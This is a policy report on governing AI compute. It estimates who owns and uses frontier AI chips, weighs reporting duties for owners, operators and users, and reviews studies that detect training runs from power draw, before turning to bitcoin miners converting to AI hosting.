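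Missing sites could change those numbers, but not by much. If Epoch AI overlooked one site of 170,000 H100e that belongs to a company outside the top six, reaching 90 per cent would take seven companies. If it overlooked 20 owners, each with a single site of 130,000 H100e, the total would rise to 9.3 million and 22 owners would hold 90 per cent of it, which is still a few dozen at most.

The choice of 100,000 H100e matters more. With the newest chips, a site that size needs only about 83 MW of IT power, which is below Epoch AI's usual minimum for including a site. A developer that needed only 10^26 operations, which is more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, could finish in 90 days with 19,000 H100e and about 16 MW. Nobody has a reliable public count of sites that small. There could easily be several times as many owners at that level, and specialist clouds would make up a much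 larger share of them.

### The data that would settle the count

Chipmakers' sales records would be the most useful addition. Nvidia already estimates how much it sells to customers who buy through server assemblers, because it must report its dependence on large customers to investors. If Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD told a regulator who the final buyer of each large order was, the regulator could replace most of the analysts' guesses and find out who owns the unlisted 16 per cent. The records would not reveal resale or smuggling. To detect those, someone would have to check that the chips had arrived and stayed in place.

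The regulator would also need a list of all sites of about 16 MW or more and who owns the chips at each. Electricity companies know which customers draw that much power, though not always what they use it for, and a host with several tenants might appear as a single customer.

Sales and electricity records would still not show which chips work together. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they have the same chip owner or facility operator, whether or not a network links them, so a site with 200,000 H100e might be one frontier cluster or ten separate systems for ten customers. Google's seven large sites might also support a larger training run together than any one of them could alone, if Google has connected them well enough.

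The 2023 US executive order called for owners of large clusters to report much of this information. A similar rule today would show whether Epoch AI's list of large American sites is complete. It might not identify the owner of the 280,000 H100e at Nusajaya unless that owner is an American company.

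## Owners and users and which of them would have to be covered

OpenAI would barely appear in a register of chip owners, although it probably used more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than any other developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own millions of chips, but many of those chips run other companies' work. Of the companies in this and the previous section's tables, only Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are both large owners and leading developers.

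Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. The figures cover chips in operation, regardless of who owns them.

| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
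| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

### How good the estimates are

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of capacity. Epoch AI converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia products as everyone else. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million H100e.

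Anthropic has made no similar disclosure. The main source for its capacity is a memo to investors from its competitor OpenAI, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. By that measure Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip. Some independent evidence supports the total. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus, where Anthropic is probably the only or main user, had 470,000 H100e at the time, and Anthropic was also renting chips elsewhere.

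The figures for Google and Meta depend on guesses about how each company divides its own chips. For Google DeepMind, the sum is:

4.98 million H100e owned × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025. Businesses buy access to DeepMind's models through Google Cloud, and Epoch AI guesses that the models used 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, which gives the overall figure of 46 per cent. For Meta, Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory had about half of the working chips, an estimate it calls "vibe-sy", and adds a small amount of rented capacity.

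SpaceXAI's figure combines 554,000 H100e at the two Colossus sites with about 61,000 elsewhere. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher estimate of 635,000, which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of another cluster was already running.

### What share of the world's chips the five developers use

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The share of the world's AI computing power this represents depends on how long chips take to go into operation after a vendor books the sale. Epoch AI gives world totals for delays of one and two quarters.

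| Assumed delay | World stock, end of 2025 | Five developers' share |
|---|---|---|
| None (all chips sold) | 20 million H100e | 31% |
| One quarter | 16 million H100e | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 million H100e | 51% |

The delay matters this much because the world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025. Chips sold in the last three months made up about a fifth of all those sold by the end of the year.

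The lowest share is certainly too low, because it compares chips in use with a total that includes chips not yet in use. The highest is probably too high. Epoch AI has already reduced its figures for Google and Meta to allow for a delay, typically of about one quarter, but if the delay were two quarters, those companies would also have had fewer chips running. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for the share of Google's and Meta's chips in operation, the five developers' total falls to about 5.6 million, or 47 per cent of 12 million.

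The middle figure, 38 per cent, is the most reasonable of the three. CoreWeave once needed about three months to install new hardware and had cut that to weeks by late 2025, although chips can also spend time with the firms that assemble servers. The developers' own figures are also uncertain. The five would have had 4.3 million H100e between them if all were at the bottom of their ranges, and 8.8 million if all were at the top. Neither total is likely, since some of the errors should cancel out.

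### What a rule on owners would cover

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI owned nearly all the chips that the five developers used. These seven companies also owned about 78 per cent of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. If they owned the same share of chips in operation, and the delay was one quarter, they had about 12.5 million H100e running. The five developers used 6.1 million, roughly half of that.

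A rule on the seven owners would therefore cover the five developers almost completely, along with a roughly equal amount of computing power used for other work. Meta, for example, uses large models to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, and industry analysts estimated in mid-2025 that this took 50 to 60 per cent of its GPUs. Google has a similar advertising business and also rents chips to outside customers. Epoch AI suggests that much of the world's remaining capacity goes to smaller language-model developers, to people running open-weight models, and to models for images, biology and robotics.

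Covering all of a company's chips adds little work, since Meta, for example, has to file one report whether it declares half its chips or all of them. Meta could also move a GPU from advertising to frontier research without buying anything, so a regulator who wants to know where frontier training could happen would need to count that GPU. But the regulator would learn very little from a company-wide total about where frontier training is actually happening.

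### What a rule on users would cover

A rule covering the five developers would reach most frontier training outside China without affecting the advertising systems or ordinary cloud customers, but the list would need some additions. Epoch AI (2026) started with American companies and names the leading Chinese laboratories as examples of developers that belong in such a count. It also does not know how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own large models. New developers can join the list by leasing computing power.

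The rule would also have to define which chips count toward a developer's computing power, because companies account for them differently. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls, and these may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic has similar arrangements with cloud companies, but it pays for the chips and books all the revenue. If each company followed its own accounts, Anthropic would report the chips used in these arrangements and OpenAI would not. The difference mostly affects inference, so it matters less for a rule about training, but it could make comparisons between developers' totals misleading.

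The harder problem is checking what users report. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing describes software that distributes its work among different kinds of chips at several cloud companies. Each supplier knows about only its own part, so only Anthropic knows the total. If Anthropic left a supplier out of its report, a regulator with no records from owners could not easily tell.

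### How Colossus 1 changed users

SpaceXAI was probably the only user of Colossus 1, its first data centre in Memphis, until May 2026. On 6 May, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic would get access to the site's more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. According to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), Anthropic said it would use the whole site and have the capacity within the month. Epoch AI estimates that capacity at about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

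The chips stayed in the same building and belonged to the same company, so a register of owners would have shown no change. A register of users would have shown Anthropic taking over one of the world's better-known AI clusters in less than a month.

What the chips were used for probably changed too. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* linked the deal to higher limits for customers, which suggests the chips were used for inference. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 for inference because the site's mixture of chip types made it inefficient for training SpaceXAI's Grok models. SpaceXAI's announcement, however, listed training among the cluster's capabilities. SpaceXAI's next model, Grok 5, was in training at Colossus 2 that month, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

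Anthropic might not stay at the Colossus sites for long. Under the terms that SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, published in June, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites. After the first three months, either company could leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these terms with those in Anthropic's October prospectus. By then the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company could give notice under one agreement until January 2027 or under the other until March 2027. SpaceX had told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

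SpaceX already has other tenants. Even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from it for $920 million a month from October 2026, and the start-up Reflection AI signed a smaller deal.

Quarterly reports of who uses each cluster could be up to three months out of date, which is too slow when a tenant can take over a whole site in weeks. It would work better to require a report within a few days of a large tenant arriving or leaving. This would add little work, because the owner and the tenant have to sign a contract anyway.

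### Duties on owners, operators and users

Owners, operators and users each know something that the others may not, so it matters who has to report what.

| Role | What it knows | What it could hide | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Which chips it bought, where they are and who pays for them | Chips held through a subsidiary or joint venture; how much its own laboratory uses | Undeclared chips or tenants |
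| Operator | Which machines work together, how much power they draw and how long jobs run | Altered logs; one linked cluster reported as several small ones | False records, or ignoring a lawful order to stop a job |
| User | What it is training, and its total use across all suppliers | A run split among suppliers; training described as inference | An undeclared or forbidden training run |

The user is the fairest party to hold responsible for a training run, because it decides what to train. It may also be the hardest to enforce rules against. A foreign developer that rents chips in Texas could ignore a letter from the US government, while the owner has a building there that inspectors can enter. The operator is the only one of the three that can always stop a job quickly, though it may not know what the job is.

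The 2023 US executive order placed no separate duty on operators. Its wording would leave unclear who had to report a cluster under Oracle's "bring-your-own hardware" contracts, since Oracle and the customer could each plausibly say the other possessed it. A regulator could require reports from both and then delete the duplicates.

Cloud companies make useful intermediaries for a regulator, but the SpaceX deal gives SpaceX a strong reason to overlook a tenant's violations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. That is one more reason for the regulator, rather than SpaceX, to decide when to cut off a tenant. SpaceX could reasonably be required to carry out the order, provided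 the law protected it from a claim for breach of contract.

Comparing an owner's report with a user's is a good way to catch mistakes and lies, but only when the owner and user are separate companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent from other companies, accounted for 48 per cent of the five developers' computing power at the end of 2025. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI owned and used nearly all the rest themselves.

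Anthropic is also taking on more roles itself. Forlini reports that around the end of September 2026 it began signing purchase commitments and leases for its Anthropic Direct programme. Its partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A law that listed Anthropic only as a user would soon need amending. It would be safer to attach each duty to a role and have a company that fills several roles report under all of them.

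### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders currently infer who uses which chips from partial disclosures in financial filings. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. CoreWeave reported that two unnamed customers provided 45 and 20 per cent of its revenue in early 2026, and Epoch AI believes they are Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a filing since its June prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so the public learned the new terms of their lease from Anthropic.

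Published chip counts often do not identify users. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), for example, lists Nvidia GPUs by owner or operator and does not count them again for tenants. This sensibly avoids double-counting, but it means the Colossus 1 lease would not change any company's count.

A regulator could settle most of the question by comparing reports from owners and developers. The owner of each large site would report how many chips of each type were in operation, how many its own AI laboratory had, and which tenants had enough for a frontier run. A reasonable starting threshold might be 19,000 H100e, enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. Each large developer would report its total and name its suppliers, including any that provided less than the threshold at one site. If Anthropic reported 280,000 H100e in Memphis and SpaceXAI reported leasing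 it 200,000, the regulator could ask both companies about the missing 80,000.

The reports would have to name the final user as well as the immediate customer. If Microsoft, itself a cloud company, rented chips from CoreWeave and supplied them to a developer, CoreWeave's records might list only Microsoft.

Google's and Meta's internal figures would improve the public estimates most. The range for Google DeepMind alone spans 1.5 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all of Anthropic's use. But Google would first need to know what to count. When a DeepMind model writes the summary at the top of a Google search, the chips running it could reasonably count as part of either the laboratory or the search business. Epoch AI has no firm definition of frontier work, so the law would have to supply one. Companies should probably report the chips they use for research and training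 separately, although that figure would be much harder to check than the total number of chips.

The regulator would have to keep much of this confidential. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its chips and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and its need for computing power. Publishing every developer's capacity site by site would give Anthropic's other competitors the same information.

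## Telling training clusters from inference fleets inside one operator's holdings

If a large company told a regulator which of its chips train models and which run models for customers, the regulator might be able to ignore the second group. A rule on a few dozen companies would then cover only their training clusters. This is worth doing only if training uses a small part of each company's computing power, and it is safe only if someone outside the company can check what the chips are doing.

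### How developers divide their computing power

Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing power roughly equally in 2025 between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training, with perhaps slightly more than half going to R&D. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D computing that year, which is 55 per cent of the $16.3 billion the company reportedly spent on cloud computing. In an analysis of AI companies' profits, Epoch AI assumed that 40 per cent of OpenAI's computing went to inference.

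| Developer and year | R&D computing | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

Anthropic's inference figure is indirect. Epoch AI worked it out from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue.

Anthropic's accounts show no sign yet that inference is becoming its main use of compute as it gains customers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs almost quadrupled to $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that money went to R&D and less than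 a third to serving customers.

R&D computing covers much more than the training runs that produce finished models. Developers also run experiments, generate synthetic data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent, of OpenAI's R&D computing costs in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

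OpenAI's 9.6 per cent is a rough estimate. The total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. The largest run was probably GPT-4.5's, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The shares are also of spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final runs' share of computation was probably higher.

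The reach of a rule on "training clusters" would therefore depend heavily on how it defined training. If it covered only final runs, it would have applied to about 7 per cent of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 and excluded the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If it covered all R&D, it would have applied to 74 per cent that year and more than half in 2025. Exempting inference would then remove less than half of OpenAI's chips.

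The exemption would remove more at Google, where Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 46 per cent of the working chips at the end of 2025. If DeepMind divides its share as OpenAI does, R&D uses about 23 per cent of Google's working chips.

Wherever the line between training and inference falls, the exempt chips could still do a lot of training. Half of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e. At 34 per cent of peak speed, and with fast enough links, those chips could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in ten days.

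### Why the boundary moves

The same GPU can train a model in the morning and run inference for customers in the afternoon. A whole site can switch uses within weeks, as Colossus 1 probably did in May 2026.

When a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers, the developer cannot as easily reassign the chips to training. Epoch AI estimates that such arrangements accounted for roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. A regulator could reasonably leave those chips off Anthropic's list, but they would have to stay on another operator's list because the cloud company could still reassign them.

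Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference hard to define, even when no chips move from one to the other. In this stage of training, a model writes many attempts at a problem. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, the same work chips do for customers. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in the earlier stages of training but much less in reinforcement learning, because so much of it is inference.

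A developer might generate a model's practice attempts on one set of chips and use them to adjust the model on another. If a law counted only the adjustments as training, it would miss much of the computation behind the new model. It would be better to count all computing whose output is used to train a model, including the computing that generates synthetic data. But that definition depends on how the output is used later, which nobody can learn by watching the chips. Answering a mathematics problem takes the same computation whether the answer goes to a student or into a training set.

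### Separating the uses by building and network

A regulator could require some sites to have networks too slow for training, so that it would not have to monitor their work. Scher and Thiergart suggest first excluding data centres that could not support a large run, then limiting the connections inside some of the others. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal links but a very slow link to everything outside. The group could run a large model and send out text, but could not exchange the updates that a larger training run needs.

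Rough arithmetic shows why this could work. If the link carries one gigabit a second and the group writes 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each, the text uses about 0.3 per cent of the link. If the group instead joins a training run for a model with 100 billion parameters and has to send one byte per parameter after each step, each exchange would take more than 13 minutes, while a normal training step takes about a second.

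Scher and Thiergart think that limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips would require only small changes to existing technology, and that inspectors could check the limits without seeing anyone's code. A great advantage is that cables are easier to inspect than computations. But the hardware would be less valuable, because its owner could no longer switch it to training when customers were asleep. Methods of training over slow links may also improve, which would make the limits less effective. The isolated groups could still generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, since those are only text and can be sent over a slow link.

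Alternatively, a regulator could leave the network alone and classify the work from measurements such as power draw. Companies could keep moving chips between training and inference, and the regulator would track the changes. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this would probably be difficult against a government determined to cheat, though easier if inspectors could briefly see the code. Ansari reported that classifiers had identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy on records from an MIT computing cluster whose users had no reason to hide anything. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, but researchers have since published several.

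### Why training shows up in power draw

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. The chips process a batch of data (the forward pass), work out how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and update the parameters (or weights). In a large run, the chips must also pool their results, and every chip waits for the slowest. Power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they communicate.

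A training cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second, according to published measurements used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The calculating phase takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each training step, and power drops by about 30 per cent between these phases. The swings are large enough that electricity grid operators treat them as an engineering problem.

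The chips' power draw also fluctuates during inference, but not at regular intervals. Customers' requests arrive and finish at different times, and the software changes the mix of requests it is processing at every step.

A large synchronised run should stand out from the background more clearly than a small one, provided the background is random. Synchronised fluctuations in power demand grow in proportion to the number of chips, while independent ones grow only with its square root. If 10,000 chips each drop by 250 watts at the same moment, the site's demand falls by 2.5 MW. If they drop at random moments, the total typically varies by about 25 kW.

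### Measurements on real chips

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work, at ten million readings a second. The traces covered training and inference with 17 open-weight models of 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 non-AI workloads.

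Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip briefly draws less power, probably because memory speed limits this part of the step. Keeping only one reading in 256 hardly reduced accuracy, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

The test was slightly easier than a real inspection might be, because every training trace contained at least one complete weight update. An inspector who recorded a random five seconds of a run with longer steps might not capture one. Each trace also contained only one kind of work.

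*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine measurements, read once a second from sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips. They include power, temperature and memory use, and none reveals a customer's data or model. The study's 1,404 runs covered nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, on machines with up to eight GPUs.

The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training. It also did well on types of GPU that were not in the data used to build it. Training is distinguishable partly because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as only processing it.

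At a 3 per cent error rate, one check of 100,000 inference chips would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. A regulator could ignore scattered alarms and look for tens of thousands of chips that all appear to be training together, but this works only if the errors are independent. If the whole fleet is running the same unusual inference job, the classifier may flag all of it.

A regulator can also trust the built-in sensors only as far as it trusts whoever reads them. A cloud company can use them to monitor a tenant. When Google trains on its own chips, however, Google's software reads the sensors, and a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings before relying on the data. Gargiulo and Kulp's external probe avoids this problem but requires access to the machines. Abilene, with around 400,000 GPUs, would need that many probes unless inspectors checked a sample.

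### One meter for a simulated data centre

A single meter on a site's power supply would be far easier to install and protect. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea with simulated data because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. In their model, one main job uses 90 per cent of the computing power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. (Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts a finished model.) The detector must classify the main job as training or inference.

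The beat of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, so the detector has to follow it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping slices of 16 seconds and measures how far each frequency stands out from the others in its slice. It then looks for the path through the slices with the highest score:

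V = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps the path takes) ÷ number of slices

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the signal's strength at a frequency and the median strength across the band. Each frequency step is 0.0625 cycles a second. A training run that drifts slowly in frequency keeps a high score because the path can follow it with only a small penalty. Inference tends to score low because no single path stays on strong signals for long. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

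When nobody tried to hide the training, the detector found at least 96 per cent of runs with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and it found all of them when the beat drifted little or not at all. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent when the beat was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately.

The meter can be fairly basic, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent, so a meter that records only hourly consumption for billing would be useless.

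One per cent is also a high false-alarm rate for a device that makes 288 decisions a day. It would produce about three false alarms daily at each site, or nearly 300 across the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. When the researchers combined the readings over a whole day, they had only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work.

The simulation's main weakness is its model of inference, which the researchers designed themselves and have not compared with real measurements. They deliberately made it noisy so that detection would not be too easy. But some real inference may have a regular rhythm, as when a company processes a huge batch of documents overnight or devotes a group of servers to reading prompts. Those jobs could be mistaken for training. Equipment that smooths a site's power demand to protect the grid could also hide a training run that the operator was not trying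 to conceal, unless the meter were placed between that equipment and the chips.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would not show how large a training run was. Every threshold proposed so far depends on size, and a site might have permission to fine-tune models. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, examines how much computation is possible at a given power reading. Kimpson and colleagues summarise its answer by saying that power readings place only a weak limit on an operator who wants to cheat.

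### Checking work against a declaration

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a monitor that learns to recognize a company's permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of AI training. The company declares what it will run, inspectors record the chip's supply current while it runs that work, and the monitor compares later readings with the recordings.

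Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one real H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. On the test day, it detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson placed among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, which would make the monitor unusable at a large site. The test day also included no prompt reading, the kind of inference most likely to cause false alarms. When Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, one labelled every window of prompt reading as training, while the other made that mistake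 only 2.4 per cent of the time.

The monitor also depends heavily on good recordings. In one test, when given recordings from only one day, it flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Leaving out one type of declared work sometimes produced constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. In another arrangement, the omission raised the alarm threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes while appearing to work normally. Kimpson recommends regularly testing such a monitor with known training.

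An alarm would mean only that the chip was doing something the company had not declared. Scientific computing also set it off. This approach might suit a site that runs a few models predictably, but a cloud company's customers run new software every day, and inspectors would have to keep recording it.

All four studies also tested deliberate disguise, which sharply reduced detection in a few cases and often cost the operator computing power.

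### How far the experiments are from a working site

| Study | Evidence | Largest system | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Real current readings | 1 GPU | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Real readings from built-in sensors | 8 GPUs | 98.2% accuracy over all runs, including disguised ones |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site power | None | At least 96% of runs detected, 1% false alarms |
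| Kimpson | Real current readings | 1 GPU | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |

The largest real system in these experiments had eight GPUs, about one fifty-thousandth of the number at Abilene. Working sites run many jobs at once on several types of chip, and their cooling equipment also draws power. Frontier runs may be easier to detect in some ways, since thousands of chips work in step. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several GPUs was harder to conceal than training on one, but results from one to eight GPUs are weak evidence about hundreds of thousands.

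None of the four seems to report a separate result for reinforcement learning, which is a bigger gap than the scale. Detectors that look for weight updates should work while the developer is adjusting the model, but they might well label the chips that generate the model's attempts at tasks as an ordinary inference fleet, because those chips are running inference.

### Whole holdings or training clusters only

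Today, covering all of a company's clusters is safer than exempting those used for inference. Nobody has shown that an outsider can reliably tell training from inference at a working site, so an exemption would depend mostly on the company's own account. Exempting a cluster that is training the next frontier model would defeat the rule's main purpose, a much worse mistake than making a company spend a little longer on a form by counting an inference cluster unnecessarily.

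Narrower coverage would not save much. Under Shavit's inspection scheme, exempting half the world's stock of AI chips would cut the checks needed for a run the size of Grok 4's from about 2,000 a year to 1,000, a saving of one inspector.

The case for narrower coverage is stronger for more intrusive measures. Inference fleets handle customers' private conversations, which people have good reason to keep away from inspectors and monitoring devices. Frequent visits would also cost more across hundreds of buildings than at a few training sites. A sensible compromise is to count every chip a large operator owns and record its location and any large tenant, but to require advance notice of training runs and regular inspections only at the clusters the company declares for R&D. Inspectors could visit the other sites occasionally to check that they match their descriptions. Rules could be lighter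 for sites whose networks are too slow for training.

Companies could also publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three measures of how quickly AI is advancing, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor the figures. People with access to internal job records could probably determine the split far more accurately than people relying on power readings. But the records might be incomplete, so the regulator would still want an independent count of all the company's chips to check them against.

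### The trial that would settle it

Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment. A convincing trial would need a commercial site with at least several thousand linked chips, and preferably a second site with a different type of chip. The operator would follow a secret schedule of early-stage training, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, overnight batch jobs and ordinary customer traffic. A separate team would see only the meter readings and would have to say when training took place and roughly how large it was, while another group tried to fool them.

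The trial would also have to be long. If a detector raises no false alarms in a given number of hours, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 divided by that number per hour. To show that false alarms occur less than once a month at a site, the team would need about 2,160 hours of inference with no false alarms, which is 90 days at one site or nine days at ten similar sites.

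If the team caught nearly all the large runs, including those that used reinforcement learning, and met that standard for false alarms, regulators could reasonably stop inspecting inference fleets and rely on meters there. They should probably keep counting the chips, because a meter only helps at a site they know about.

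## Bitcoin miners and specialist clouds as new hosts of AI clusters

Several companies that used to make their money mining bitcoin now house AI clusters. So far, most have become landlords rather than chip owners, which matters because each new chip owner would lengthen a regulator's list of operators. Their tenants are usually specialist clouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The biggest tenant is CoreWeave, which any sensible list would already include.

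### Why miners convert

Bitcoin miners run warehouses full of machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle for a reward in new bitcoins. This takes so much electricity that miners have spent years acquiring land with large power connections. One interviewee told Fortune (2025) that only miners had both power and size.

Anyone starting a new site now has to wait for power, including the miners. The former miner TeraWulf expects the first 500 MW at a new Kentucky site in 2028 (Griffin, 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). The next 500 MW requires new generation, and the proposed gas plant is not due until 2031, though TeraWulf hopes to get some of that power in 2029.

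Mining also pays less than it used to. The reward for each block added to the bitcoin record halved in April 2024, from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoins, and will probably halve again in early 2028, according to *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals*. Ehteesham Ansari (2026) of S&P Global linked the miners' move into AI to weak bitcoin prices. At IREN, an Australian company, mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million in one quarter of 2026, while revenue from renting out AI chips rose from $71 million to $200 million, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*.

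Political opposition to data centres may make existing power connections even more valuable. The governor-elect of Texas has pledged a moratorium on data centres, according to Moadel (2026), in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*. A moratorium could also hurt some of the converted miners, since IREN and Cipher Digital, another former miner, plan all their expansion in the state.

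### What has to be rebuilt

Bitcoin mining machines cannot train AI models because their chips do only one kind of calculation. To host an AI cluster, a miner has to replace every machine and much of the surrounding infrastructure. Mining machines work separately, so they need only a basic network, and a miner can switch them off when electricity is expensive. An AI cluster needs fast links between its chips, backup power and, for the newest chips, liquid cooling.

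According to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, the miner Core Scientific began converting its mining buildings in Denton, Texas, into data centres in November 2024. The first 8 MW for AI was running seven months later, and all seven buildings were running by July 2026.

TeraWulf put up new buildings for AI at its Lake Mariner campus in New York state and kept mining bitcoin there. Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* quotes TeraWulf as saying that in September 2025 the campus had 245 MW of capacity for mining and only 22.5 MW for AI and similar work.

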